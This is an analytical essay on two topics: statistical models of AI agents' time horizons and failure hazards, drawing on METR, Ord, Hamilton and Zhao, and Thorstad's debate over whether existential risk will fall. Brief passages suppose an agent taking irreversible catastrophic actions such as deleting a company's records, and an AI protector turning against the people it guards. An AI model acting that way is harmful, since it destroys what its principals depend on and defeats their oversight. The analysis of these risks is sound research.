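The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, reports only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the data behind the 2025 results. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates also depend on the statistical model used. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

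### A constant rate of failure

The constant rate of failure per human minute that Ord proposed in 2025 gives a simpler curve than METR's:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks should succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks, since doubling the length squares the success rate. Ord suggests this would happen if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole task. It would also mean agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

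Under Ord's proposal, an agent's 80% horizon should be 32% as long as its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15. If horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated at the time, agents should reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. Ord judged that his curve fitted roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he left a formal comparison to later work.

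People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but he gets this by halving the success rate each time the length doubles. Under his own rule, he should square it, which gives 0.4%, so the human results are even further from a constant hazard than he says. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the results may reflect hidden differences in ability.

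### A hazard that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model, which would mean the hazard falls as a task goes on. k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no lower. Hamilton suggests that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while AI models keep making random errors throughout.

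A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as a constant hazard, which is one of its special cases. But these results changed Ord's mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values around 0.6. He now thinks that agents do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon than his half-life model predicted, and worse on shorter ones.

The table compares four curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The logistic row uses METR's formula with β = 1.

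| Curve | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 98.9% | 84.1% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 0.002% | 52 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 98.4% | 80.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 5.9% | 36 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 35.0% | 20.3% | 2.6% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 85.9% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 31.4% | 14.5% | 0.04 seconds |

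If two agents had the same 50% horizon, one with the human value of k, which is lower than 0.6, would succeed far more often at 16-hour tasks than one with k = 0.6, but it would fail more often at tasks of a few minutes.

### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

The logistic curve and the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 differ by at most six percentage points between 15 minutes and four hours, so they would be hard to tell apart using noisy results from a few dozen tasks. Yet one gives a 99% horizon 12 times as long as the other. Ord reports that the 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 20 for the curves fitted to METR's data.

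For short tasks, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to task length t raised to the power β under the logistic curve, and to t raised to the power k under the Weibull curve. Making failure ten times rarer therefore requires tasks ten times shorter if β is 1, but 46 times shorter if k is 0.6. The gap between the two curves' predictions widens with each improvement in reliability, even if the curves agree closely in the middle.

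Neither curve fits the data clearly better. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others, while the logistic fitted slightly better in a combined analysis. Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

More short tasks would help, but METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Almost none could be faulty. If scoring mistakes made 2% of tasks impossible to pass, no model could exceed 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Hamilton thinks separating the two curves at very high reliability would take more than 10,000 tasks.

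Human minutes may also be an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with human time, rather than assuming the form of the relationship. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly increased. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours. Between 2 and 30 minutes, an agent would seem to have almost no hazard per human minute, but only because the longer tasks were barely harder.

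### Why a curve across tasks cannot settle the direction

Zhao's objection applies to any attempt to infer a changing hazard from these curves, however accurate they are. If the tasks differ in difficulty in ways that the time humans take doesn't reflect, the curve across them can fall more slowly than an agent's chance of success on any individual task.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard λ per minute on every task, but λ varies from task to task. If λ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average chance of success on tasks of length t is

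average of exp(−λt) = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

This is METR's curve with β = 1, and also the survival curve from a gamma prior with a = 1. If we read it as the course of one attempt, the hazard is 1/(h + t), which falls steadily. It falls because the long tasks the agent completes are mostly ones that are unusually easy for their length, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

Zhao shows that the same thing can happen with a hazard that rises within each task. He assumes that the agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ), where Z is the task's hidden difficulty, s sets the time scale, and k is the Weibull shape within a task. He also assumes that Z has the same distribution at every task length. Under these assumptions, a logistic curve with steepness β could come from any k of at least β. A fitted Weibull curve likewise gives only a minimum for k,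 because mixing easy and hard tasks can flatten the curve but never steepen it.

A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore means only that k within a task is at least 0.6, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull curve fitted across the tasks had a shape of 0.53, lower than any value Hamilton reports for the best AI models. Under Zhao's assumptions, a fitted shape β above 1 does mean that the hazard within a task is rising.

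Ord had suggested in a footnote to his original proposal that tasks might have hidden differences, but he did not return to the idea when he abandoned the constant hazard. Such differences also affect the horizons. According to Zhao, Moss (2026) found in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that, once they are allowed for, the 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty or to an average over all tasks.

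### What repeated runs add

Running an agent twice on the same task gives information that the curve lacks, because the hidden difficulty is the same both times. If the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is

exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)ᵏ)

Succeeding twice at a task is therefore as hard as succeeding once at an otherwise equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. For a one-hour task, the equivalent single task lasts two hours if the hazard is constant (k = 1), 1.4 hours if k is 2, and four hours if k is 0.5.

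For example, if an agent succeeds at half of one-hour tasks and β is 0.8, the chance that two runs at the same task both succeed is 33% if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. It would be 50% if the agent either always or never solved each task. The more often runs agree, the larger the hidden differences between tasks must be. Large differences greatly flatten the curve, so the true decline within each task must be steeper than the curve suggests.

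Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that METR's runs all had the same result for 83% of the combinations of model and task, when about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. If the hazard were constant, tasks would have to be four times shorter for four runs in a row to have an even chance of all succeeding than for a single run to have that chance. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao also cites, found that they had to be about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to k of about 1.6 under Zhao's assumptions.

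Zhao's analysis covers both public releases of METR's data, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. They share 155 tasks, so the second does not independently confirm the first. In every version of his main analysis, no model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that would mean a falling hazard. These data therefore do not support the claim that agents become safer as they work, though they do not rule out a falling hazard.

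Zhao defines frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. For these models, many intervals point to a rising hazard instead, and the table gives the counts.

| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
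| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

Some estimates of k are far from 1. For GPT-5 in TH1.0, the pairs from different batches give a k of about 3.3, with an interval from about 1.9 to 8. But the TH1.1 result disappears when Zhao separates tasks by how METR obtained the human times, and he has not identified why. He did not repeat this separation for the TH1.0 pairs from different batches, which are his strongest evidence.

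Runs launched together may fail together, for instance because of a fault in the computers running them. This would make runs agree too often and a rising hazard seem more likely. Using runs from different batches avoids the problem only if nothing links the batches. Zhao calculates that leftover correlations between 0.57 and 0.77 would be enough to bring the individual TH1.0 frontier estimates back to a constant hazard. Random errors in human times would usually hide a rising hazard instead. The intervals also assume that METR's logistic curve is the right shape, that hidden difficulty does not depend on task length, and that METR did not choose which tasks to rerun in a way that distorts the comparison.

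Even if all this holds, k describes a single attempt only if a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Otherwise, a value above 1 could mean that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs for the task. A four-hour task may be more than four times as hard as a one-hour task from the first minute, without the agent becoming more likely to fail as it works. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths and repeat the runs at each length.

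### Do success rates fall faster than compounding predicts?

Using a different set of tasks, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Beyond pass@1*, that success falls faster than a constant failure rate per step would predict. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two agent programs, completing 23,392 runs in total. The conclusion is based on the results with the simpler program.

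Their evidence compares two models' success rates with what a constant failure rate per step predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks have four times as many steps, a constant rate predicts 33.0% success on them, but the model achieved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo also did worse than predicted on medium tasks. Both models did better than predicted on very long tasks. If those have eight times as many steps as short tasks, a constant rate predicts 11% for Qwen3 30B and 0.7% for Mistral Nemo, but they achieved 34.3% and 8.1%.

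The averages for all ten models also contradict the general claim. The second row of the table shows the average success rates if each model had its own constant failure rate, assuming, as the study does, that tasks double in length from one group to the next. The third row uses the smallest differences in human time that the groups allow, so it shows the highest success rates possible with a constant failure rate per human minute.

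| | Short (up to 5 min) | Medium (5–30 min) | Long (30–120 min) | Very long (over 120 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Constant rate, length doubles | 76.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| Constant rate, highest possible | 76.3% | 76.3% | 35.7% | 9.1% |

The drop from short to medium tasks is the only one larger than the doubling assumption predicts, and the difference is slight. Success on long and very long tasks is well above both predictions, and it does not fall between those two groups. This decline is slower than geometric, but for the reason Zhao gives, it doesn't show that any agent's hazard falls during a task.

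Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed faster decline to positive correlation between errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused, and offer a formula in which this correlation lowers the chance of completing every step correctly. Positive correlation should instead raise that chance. If two steps each have a 10% chance of failure, both succeed 81% of the time when failures are independent, but 90% of the time when the failures always occur together. An error that makes later errors more likely can't reduce the chance of making no errors. Persistent confusion could still matter on tasks where an agent has to recover from a mistake to succeed, but the formula doesn't describe those tasks.

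They also cite GLM-4.5 Air, which failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. This may mean that long tasks start with harder subtasks, rather than that errors accumulate along the way. Some long runs may also have ended because they reached the study's limits on the number of steps and the amount of text an agent could use.

The study is more useful as evidence about how to measure a task's length. An agent's chance of failure may depend more on how many actions it takes than on how long a person would need. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. On a scale that gives credit for partly completed work, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long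 ones. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

### Following a single attempt

To see how the hazard changes during an attempt, researchers have to record when each failure happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) does this with a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a language model chose whether to keep waiting or take the smaller reward, which ended the run. The study includes 84,540 runs by eight models.

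The models took the reward early in about one run in six. The hazard was about 6% at the first step and averaged less than 1% per step afterwards. Much of this fall could come from averaging over models and instructions with very different hazards. For instance, telling a model to act as a child multiplied the odds of giving in at any step by almost nine compared with telling it to act as an adult.

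Some models had a nearly constant hazard, some failed mostly early, and two, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, had a second period of higher risk late in the run. Hidden differences make a group's hazard fall, so they cannot explain a late rise on their own. Something about the later steps probably made those two models more likely to fail. Knowing that the wait was nearly over, or had already been long, might have this effect in this game but not in other work.

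### From failed tasks to catastrophic failure

None of these studies measures the hazard of a catastrophic failure. An agent that fails one of METR's tasks can start the next one unaffected. An agent that often fails can therefore pose a negligible risk of catastrophe if it has no access to anything it could damage permanently. An agent that almost always succeeds could be much more dangerous if one of its rare errors deleted every copy of a company's records. It could also do irreversible harm by completing a task that nobody should have given it.

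METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes early work on whether AI systems would take catastrophic actions in practice, which METR treats as a separate question from whether they are capable of them. Success rates on software tasks can help assess capability, but other evidence is needed to assess whether an agent would take such actions.

Task length also differs from time in service. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many agents could solve them separately. That is sensible for measuring ability, but each problem is another chance for a catastrophic failure. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster on each task and completes 1,000 tasks a day. After 100 days, the cumulative risk is 63%, even if no task takes longer than a minute. A 50% or even a 99% time horizon would not reveal this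 risk.

For self-driving cars, engineers already use a measure closer to what is needed, the average time between failures. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that this measure is valid because driving is continuous. Many of these failures are recoverable too, so a measure of catastrophic risk would have to count the irreversible ones separately. It would also have to record how long each version of the system had been in use.

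Developers replace AI agents so quickly that such records may be hard to collect. When METR moved to its larger set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. One reason, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), was that some models were no longer publicly available.

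## Judging whether humanity's risk will fall far enough

Researchers can rerun an AI agent on the same task, but they can't rerun human history. Humanity's experience with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens is also too short to show whether the risk is rising or falling in the long run. People who disagree about humanity's prospects therefore argue mostly about models and about what could make the risk fall.

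### What the future is worth if the risk never falls

Thorstad begins *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* with a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe, and that nothing of value happens after one. The expected value of the future is then

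V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries like this one, but at 20% it is worth only four. Thorstad uses 20% to represent "existential risk pessimism", the view that the risk this century is very high. Ord estimates the risk at one in six by 2100, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by that date.

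Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving the risk in later centuries unchanged, is then worth fr × v/r, or fv. As in the earlier calculation for a 1% cut, r cancels out, because when the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more risk but protects a shorter expected future. Halving this century's risk is worth half the value of a century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%.

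Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions to see whether pessimists can assign a larger value to reducing risk. Measuring the reduction in percentage points weakens their case, because the same reduction is worth less when the initial risk is higher. Removing 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth 50 years if the initial risk is 0.2%, but only six months if it is 20%.

Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the value of reducing risk, but mostly when the risk is already low. If a century's value grows in proportion to its distance from the present, a 10% cut in risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century and 500v when it is 0.02%. If the value grows with the square of that distance, the cut is worth 4.5v and about five million v, respectively.

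When the risk of catastrophe is high, even a permanent reduction adds little to humanity's expected future. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century adds five ninths of a century. Cutting it by nine tenths adds only 45 centuries, because the remaining 2% risk still limits the expected future to 49 centuries.

### The time of perils

A pessimist can get a much larger value by assuming that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations on many worlds might invent dangerous technologies and then face a "time of perils". Some would learn to limit their use of these technologies, and others would perish. Ord gives a similar account of the present, in which humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom.

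To model this, Thorstad assumes a risk r in each of N perilous centuries and a lower risk s in every century afterwards. The future after the perilous period is worth v(1 − s)/s to those who reach it. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the gain during the perilous period, which cannot exceed fv. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, which can be large. The table shows Thorstad's values for a 10% cut when the risk during that period is 20% per century, with the chance of getting through the period added at the top.

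| | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 1% risk per century afterwards | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% afterwards | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% afterwards | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The text of Thorstad's paper mistakenly gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk. The formula and his own table both give 16, and 160 is the figure in the table's next row. The later version, *High risk, low reward*, repeats the mistake.

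A very large value therefore requires a short perilous period and a very low risk after it. *High risk, low reward* illustrates the first requirement with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day but can expect a long and happy life afterwards. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the chance of survival is about 4 in 10³⁶, and the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

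The formula also limits Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk. Pessimism about every century does weaken it, but pessimism about only the next century or two can strengthen it. With two perilous centuries and a risk of 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% cut is worth about 2v if the perilous risk is 2% per century, but 16v if it is 20%. The second term is largest when r equals 1/N. Beyond that point, a higher risk lowers the value of a cut because humanity is less likely to survive the perilous period.

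How long a reduction lasts also matters. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán measures time in years instead of centuries so that the model can include policies whose effects are brief. In one of his examples, humanity faces a 20% risk spread evenly over the next 100 years and 0.01% a year after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is worth about 29 years of human existence. If the risk stayed at 20% per century forever, the same policy would be worth about two and a half years.

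These models show how valuable a fall in risk would be, but not whether to expect one. Thorstad points out that pessimists usually blame today's danger on powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise, and anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain what will reduce it.

### Growing wiser

Sagan wrote that if people kept accumulating power without wisdom, "we will surely destroy ourselves". Bostrom suggests that an optimist might expect prejudice to recede this century and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Ord treats humanity as a young agent that could acquire virtues of its own, such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individual people stayed much the same.

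Thorstad objects that none of them explains how these changes would produce a large enough fall. Going from 20% to 0.1% per century requires a 200-fold reduction. Bostrom's trends are real but modest, and Thorstad argues that the virtues Ord lists wouldn't be enough either. On unity, he reasons that a country with 5% of the world's people already has a reason to protect that 5%, so uniting the world could make survival at most twenty times as important to whoever governs. (He says that many countries are this large. Only India and China are, but for the United States the factor would still be only about 24.)

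This calculation puts an upper limit on how much more a united world would care about survival, but not on how much safer it would be. A world without rival armies would have much less reason to keep nuclear weapons, so unity might remove some dangers almost entirely. Unity would do less to stop a small group from releasing a pathogen.

Thorstad's doubts about patience are harder to answer. Some governments have appointed commissioners to represent future generations. But people would have to make large sacrifices for distant descendants, and voters may reject a government much more patient than they are. Ord could still be right that several virtues together would be enough, but he has not shown how, or why it would happen within a few centuries.

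### Buying safety

There is an economic argument that risk will fall as people get richer, even if they become no wiser or more patient. With more wealth, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to pay more for safety. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising as a country industrialises and falling once its people can afford to clean up. They call this rise and fall an environmental Kuznets curve.

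Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applies the idea to human survival. In his model, the hazard is proportional to

Cᵉ/Hᵇ

where C is total consumption, H is total spending on safety, and e and b measure how strongly each affects the danger. If both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2 to the power e − b. With his illustrative values of 0.4 and 0.3, that is a rise of about 7% for every doubling. A society that always spent the same share of its income on safety would therefore become more dangerous as it grew.

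A society that chooses its spending to suit its members would move workers and scientists into safety work as it became richer. Whether this would reduce the risk enough depends partly on γ, a number that measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit if γ is 1, and less than the previous doubling if γ is higher. Aschenbrenner cites evidence that γ is realistically above 1, in which case the hazard eventually falls exponentially, so its total over all time is finite and humanity has a chance of never destroying itself.

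But if e is too much larger than b, catastrophe is certain whatever society does. Long-run progress in safety technology depends on the number of researchers, and therefore on population growth, which also makes the economy larger and more dangerous. Published estimates of how research output responds to the number of researchers imply a limit somewhere between e = 1.5b and e = 3b. Above that limit, the hazard would keep rising even if nearly everyone worked on safety. Stopping population growth would not help, because it would also stop progress in safety and leave the hazard constant. Aschenbrenner considers it surprisingly possible that e is above the limit, and he could not find good data on spending on safety.

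Thorstad calls this kind of model probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. Pessimists worry most about AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as technology advances rather than as consumption grows. Safety research can also create risks. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it, and Ord thinks mining and military uses would make such an accident or attack more likely than a natural impact.

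Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, answers the first objection by letting technology itself raise the hazard. Technology determines how much people could consume, and a planner decides how much of that to give up for safety. At the best choice, the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the damage from the extra risk, which is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. If γ is above 1, the benefit of another 1% shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off, so the planner keeps lowering the hazard.

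In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the total hazard over time to be finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and the hazard is about 0.1% a year today. It rises for another 25 years, to a little under 0.2%, and then falls, eventually halving about every 170 years. The model leaves out natural disasters, so its 65% chance of survival is the chance that humanity never destroys itself.

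The planner discounts the future at 2% a year, so the result doesn't depend on special concern for distant generations. But the model assumes that a society could make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on protection. If that is false, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls towards zero. Thorstad's point about asteroid deflection is a reason to doubt the assumption, at least for some dangers.

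He also doubts that governments will choose the best policy. Safety is a global public good, so each country would rather leave the cost to others, and short election cycles favour immediate results. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy may be far from optimal. They quote Ord's estimate that people spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think this leaves out most of the relevant effort, such as the cost of regulation.

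Suppose governments always count only a twentieth of the harm a catastrophe would do, and the simulation's other numbers stay the same. By a rough calculation, the hazard then rises for about 135 years, to around 1.7% a year, and the chance of survival drops from 65% to about 2%. The total hazard is still finite, because governments that undervalue safety by a constant factor do eventually respond. So if Thorstad's objection is right, survival could be very unlikely in this model, though catastrophe would not be certain.

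*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds a reason to expect too little spending. People who may soon be extinct have less reason to invest in the future, so a greater danger can weaken the incentive to prevent it. The effect is smaller when people are already more impatient. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a permanent benefit is worth 50 times its yearly value, and a 20% extinction risk per century lowers that only to about 45 times. At a rate of 0.1%, the same risk would lower it from 1,000 times to about 310.

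### Whether faster technology is safer

If richer societies spend more on safety, it may be better to get rich quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first make this argument without any planner, assuming that each level of technology has its own annual hazard. A society that spends ten years at a level with a 0.1% annual hazard accumulates about 1% of risk there, and spending only five years there would halve that. Moving faster therefore reduces the total hazard over all levels if that total is finite, but if it is infinite, catastrophe is certain at either speed.

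Stopping technological progress would leave the hazard at its present level forever, which makes catastrophe certain. Returning to the technology of 1924 might be safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the dangers of the past century again. In the simulation with a planner, jumping technology ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates. If the dangerous technology grows as the square root of time, the hazard falls fast enough to leave about a 14% chance of survival. If it grows as time to the power 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but its sum over time is infinite, so the chance of survival is zero.

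The argument also doesn't work in the same way for transition risks, which come from introducing a technology rather than continuing to have it. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, inventing things faster only brings the same risks forward. Stopping invention would then be the safest choice, because it would avoid the risks of later inventions. If several inventions are more dangerous together than one after another, speed adds risk. Good policy can offset this when one safety measure covers many experiments, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. It helps less when every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

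### Settling other planets

Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to settle space, because a species on one planet can die in a single disaster. An asteroid or supervolcano is very unlikely to destroy life on two planets at nearly the same time, so settlements would be effective backups against natural disasters.

However, natural disasters are a tiny part of the danger that worries pessimists. Ord puts the natural risk at 1 in 10,000 for the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. Removing the natural risk would lower the total from about 16.67% to 16.66%. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine could take over the Earth but not deal with a few colonists on Mars, or that people could infect everyone on Earth but not get a pathogen to Mars.

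Settlements might do better against some human-made dangers than he suggests. The journey to Mars takes months, so a fast-acting disease would become apparent on the way, though a pathogen designed to stay dormant might not. Like any set of backups, settlements can't protect against common-cause failures, the dangers that could reach all of them. If a tenth of a 20% risk per century came from such dangers, no number of settlements could lower the risk below 2%, and the future would be worth at most 49 centuries.

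Distance between settlements would eventually make it rarer for a single cause to destroy them all. Thorstad grants that people spread across many light years might have years to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but he expects spreading that far to take many millennia. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving two millennia. Conflict between settlements could also create new dangers.

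Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of the subject in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, but agrees that reducing one risk is not enough if the others remain. In the companion essay *Extinction risk and longtermism*, he argues that space settlement isn't wildly unlikely to end the danger permanently.

Settling other planets seems more useful for prolonging safety than for achieving it. If people stopped endangering themselves but the natural risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would last about a million years on average. This is the bottom row of Thorstad's table, where a 10% cut is worth at most 160 centuries. To last much longer, people would also have to protect themselves from natural disasters, and living on several planets is one of the few known ways.

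### Advanced AI as protector or threat

In a footnote to both versions of his paper, Thorstad mentions that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk, but he does not discuss this argument because it raises too many questions for one paper. His conclusion that the case for a time of perils is weak therefore covers the arguments from wisdom, growth and space, but not the AI argument, which many of his opponents take most seriously.

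*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives two reasons to think that AI poses less lasting danger than a constant hazard would imply. Artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may be impossible. If it is possible, much of the danger may come during the transition to it, and people who survive the transition may not face that danger again. The essay adds that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all competitors might neutralise the other risks.

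If superintelligence is impossible, it can't threaten humanity or protect it from other risks. Suppose humanity survives the arrival of AI but still faces a 5% risk per century from everything else. Its future is worth 19 centuries. If AI lowers that risk to 0.01%, the future is worth 9,999. Almost all of the value therefore depends on how AI affects the other risks, as well as on whether people survive its arrival.

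A protector could also fail. If it had a 1% chance per century of breaking down in a way that destroyed humanity, or of turning against the people it protected, the risk per century could never fall below 1% and the future would be worth at most 99 centuries. Error correction would not help if the protector's original goals were mistaken. AI could plausibly reduce risk further and faster than wisdom, wealth or space settlement, but it is also one of the main reasons pessimists think the present risk is so high.

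### How likely a lasting fall has to be

Critics of Thorstad reply that they don't have to prove that the risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that the figure was a subjective judgement, though 0.5% seemed too low.

Even a small probability that risk will fall far enough can account for most of the expected value of reducing risk now. Suppose we are 90% confident that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever. We give the remaining 10% to a time of perils, in which the risk is 20% in this century and the next, then one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 0.1v in the first case and about 16,000v in the second. Its expected value is therefore about 1,600v, nearly all of it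 from the time of perils. That case would contribute less than 0.1v only if our credence in it were below about 1 in 160,000.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a more general objection to arguments of this kind. These arguments keep the expected value small only if the probability of a huge future shrinks in proportion to its size. In Thorstad's table, when the perilous period is short, a tenfold lower later risk makes a cut in present risk about ten times as valuable. To cancel this, our credence in the lower later risk would also have to be ten times smaller. If we gave 1% credence to a later risk of 0.1%, for example, we would have to give 0.1% credence to a later risk of 0.01%. It is hard to see why our credences should follow that rule, since a technology that can lower the risk to 0.01% might not find it ten times harder to reach 0.001%.

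Trammell went further in the forum thread *is there actually a standard or convincing response to david* (2025), writing that every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". But the example he worked through was about asteroid monitoring and a different paper, so it does not settle whether humanity's risk will fall.

A sceptic in the same thread replied that reducing near-term risk might hardly change the chance of reaching lasting safety. He argued that the easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026, and he knew of no model showing how a near-term reduction would raise the chance of long-run survival.

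Thorstad's formula models how reducing risk now changes humanity's chance of reaching safety. If two perilous centuries each carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, cutting the first century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of reaching safety from 64% to 65.6%. But the formula assumes that a humanity saved this century has the same prospects as one that was never in danger, and hidden differences between the two could make that false.

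Suppose humanity is equally likely to be fragile, with a 40% risk every century, or robust, with no risk. The risk this century is 20% on average, and humanity has a 50% chance of lasting indefinitely. Yet cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth only 0.05v, or five years, because the cut helps only if humanity is fragile, and in that case humanity will almost certainly die out soon anyway.

Thinking a long future moderately likely is therefore not enough to make risk reduction enormously valuable. Thorstad's critics have to defend both the claim that humanity is in real danger now and the claim that, if it survives, it will soon become very safe. AI fits this combination well if its arrival is a single dangerous step that leads to reliable protection, but poorly if any world careless enough to come close to disaster with AI would be just as careless with the next technology.

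To keep the expected value small, Thorstad has to give a reason for near-zero credence in the combined claim, and the weakness of the existing arguments for a fall in risk is not enough. He could do this by showing that some danger has a minimum level that no technology or institution can lower, or that new technologies will keep creating dangers as fast as people remove old ones.

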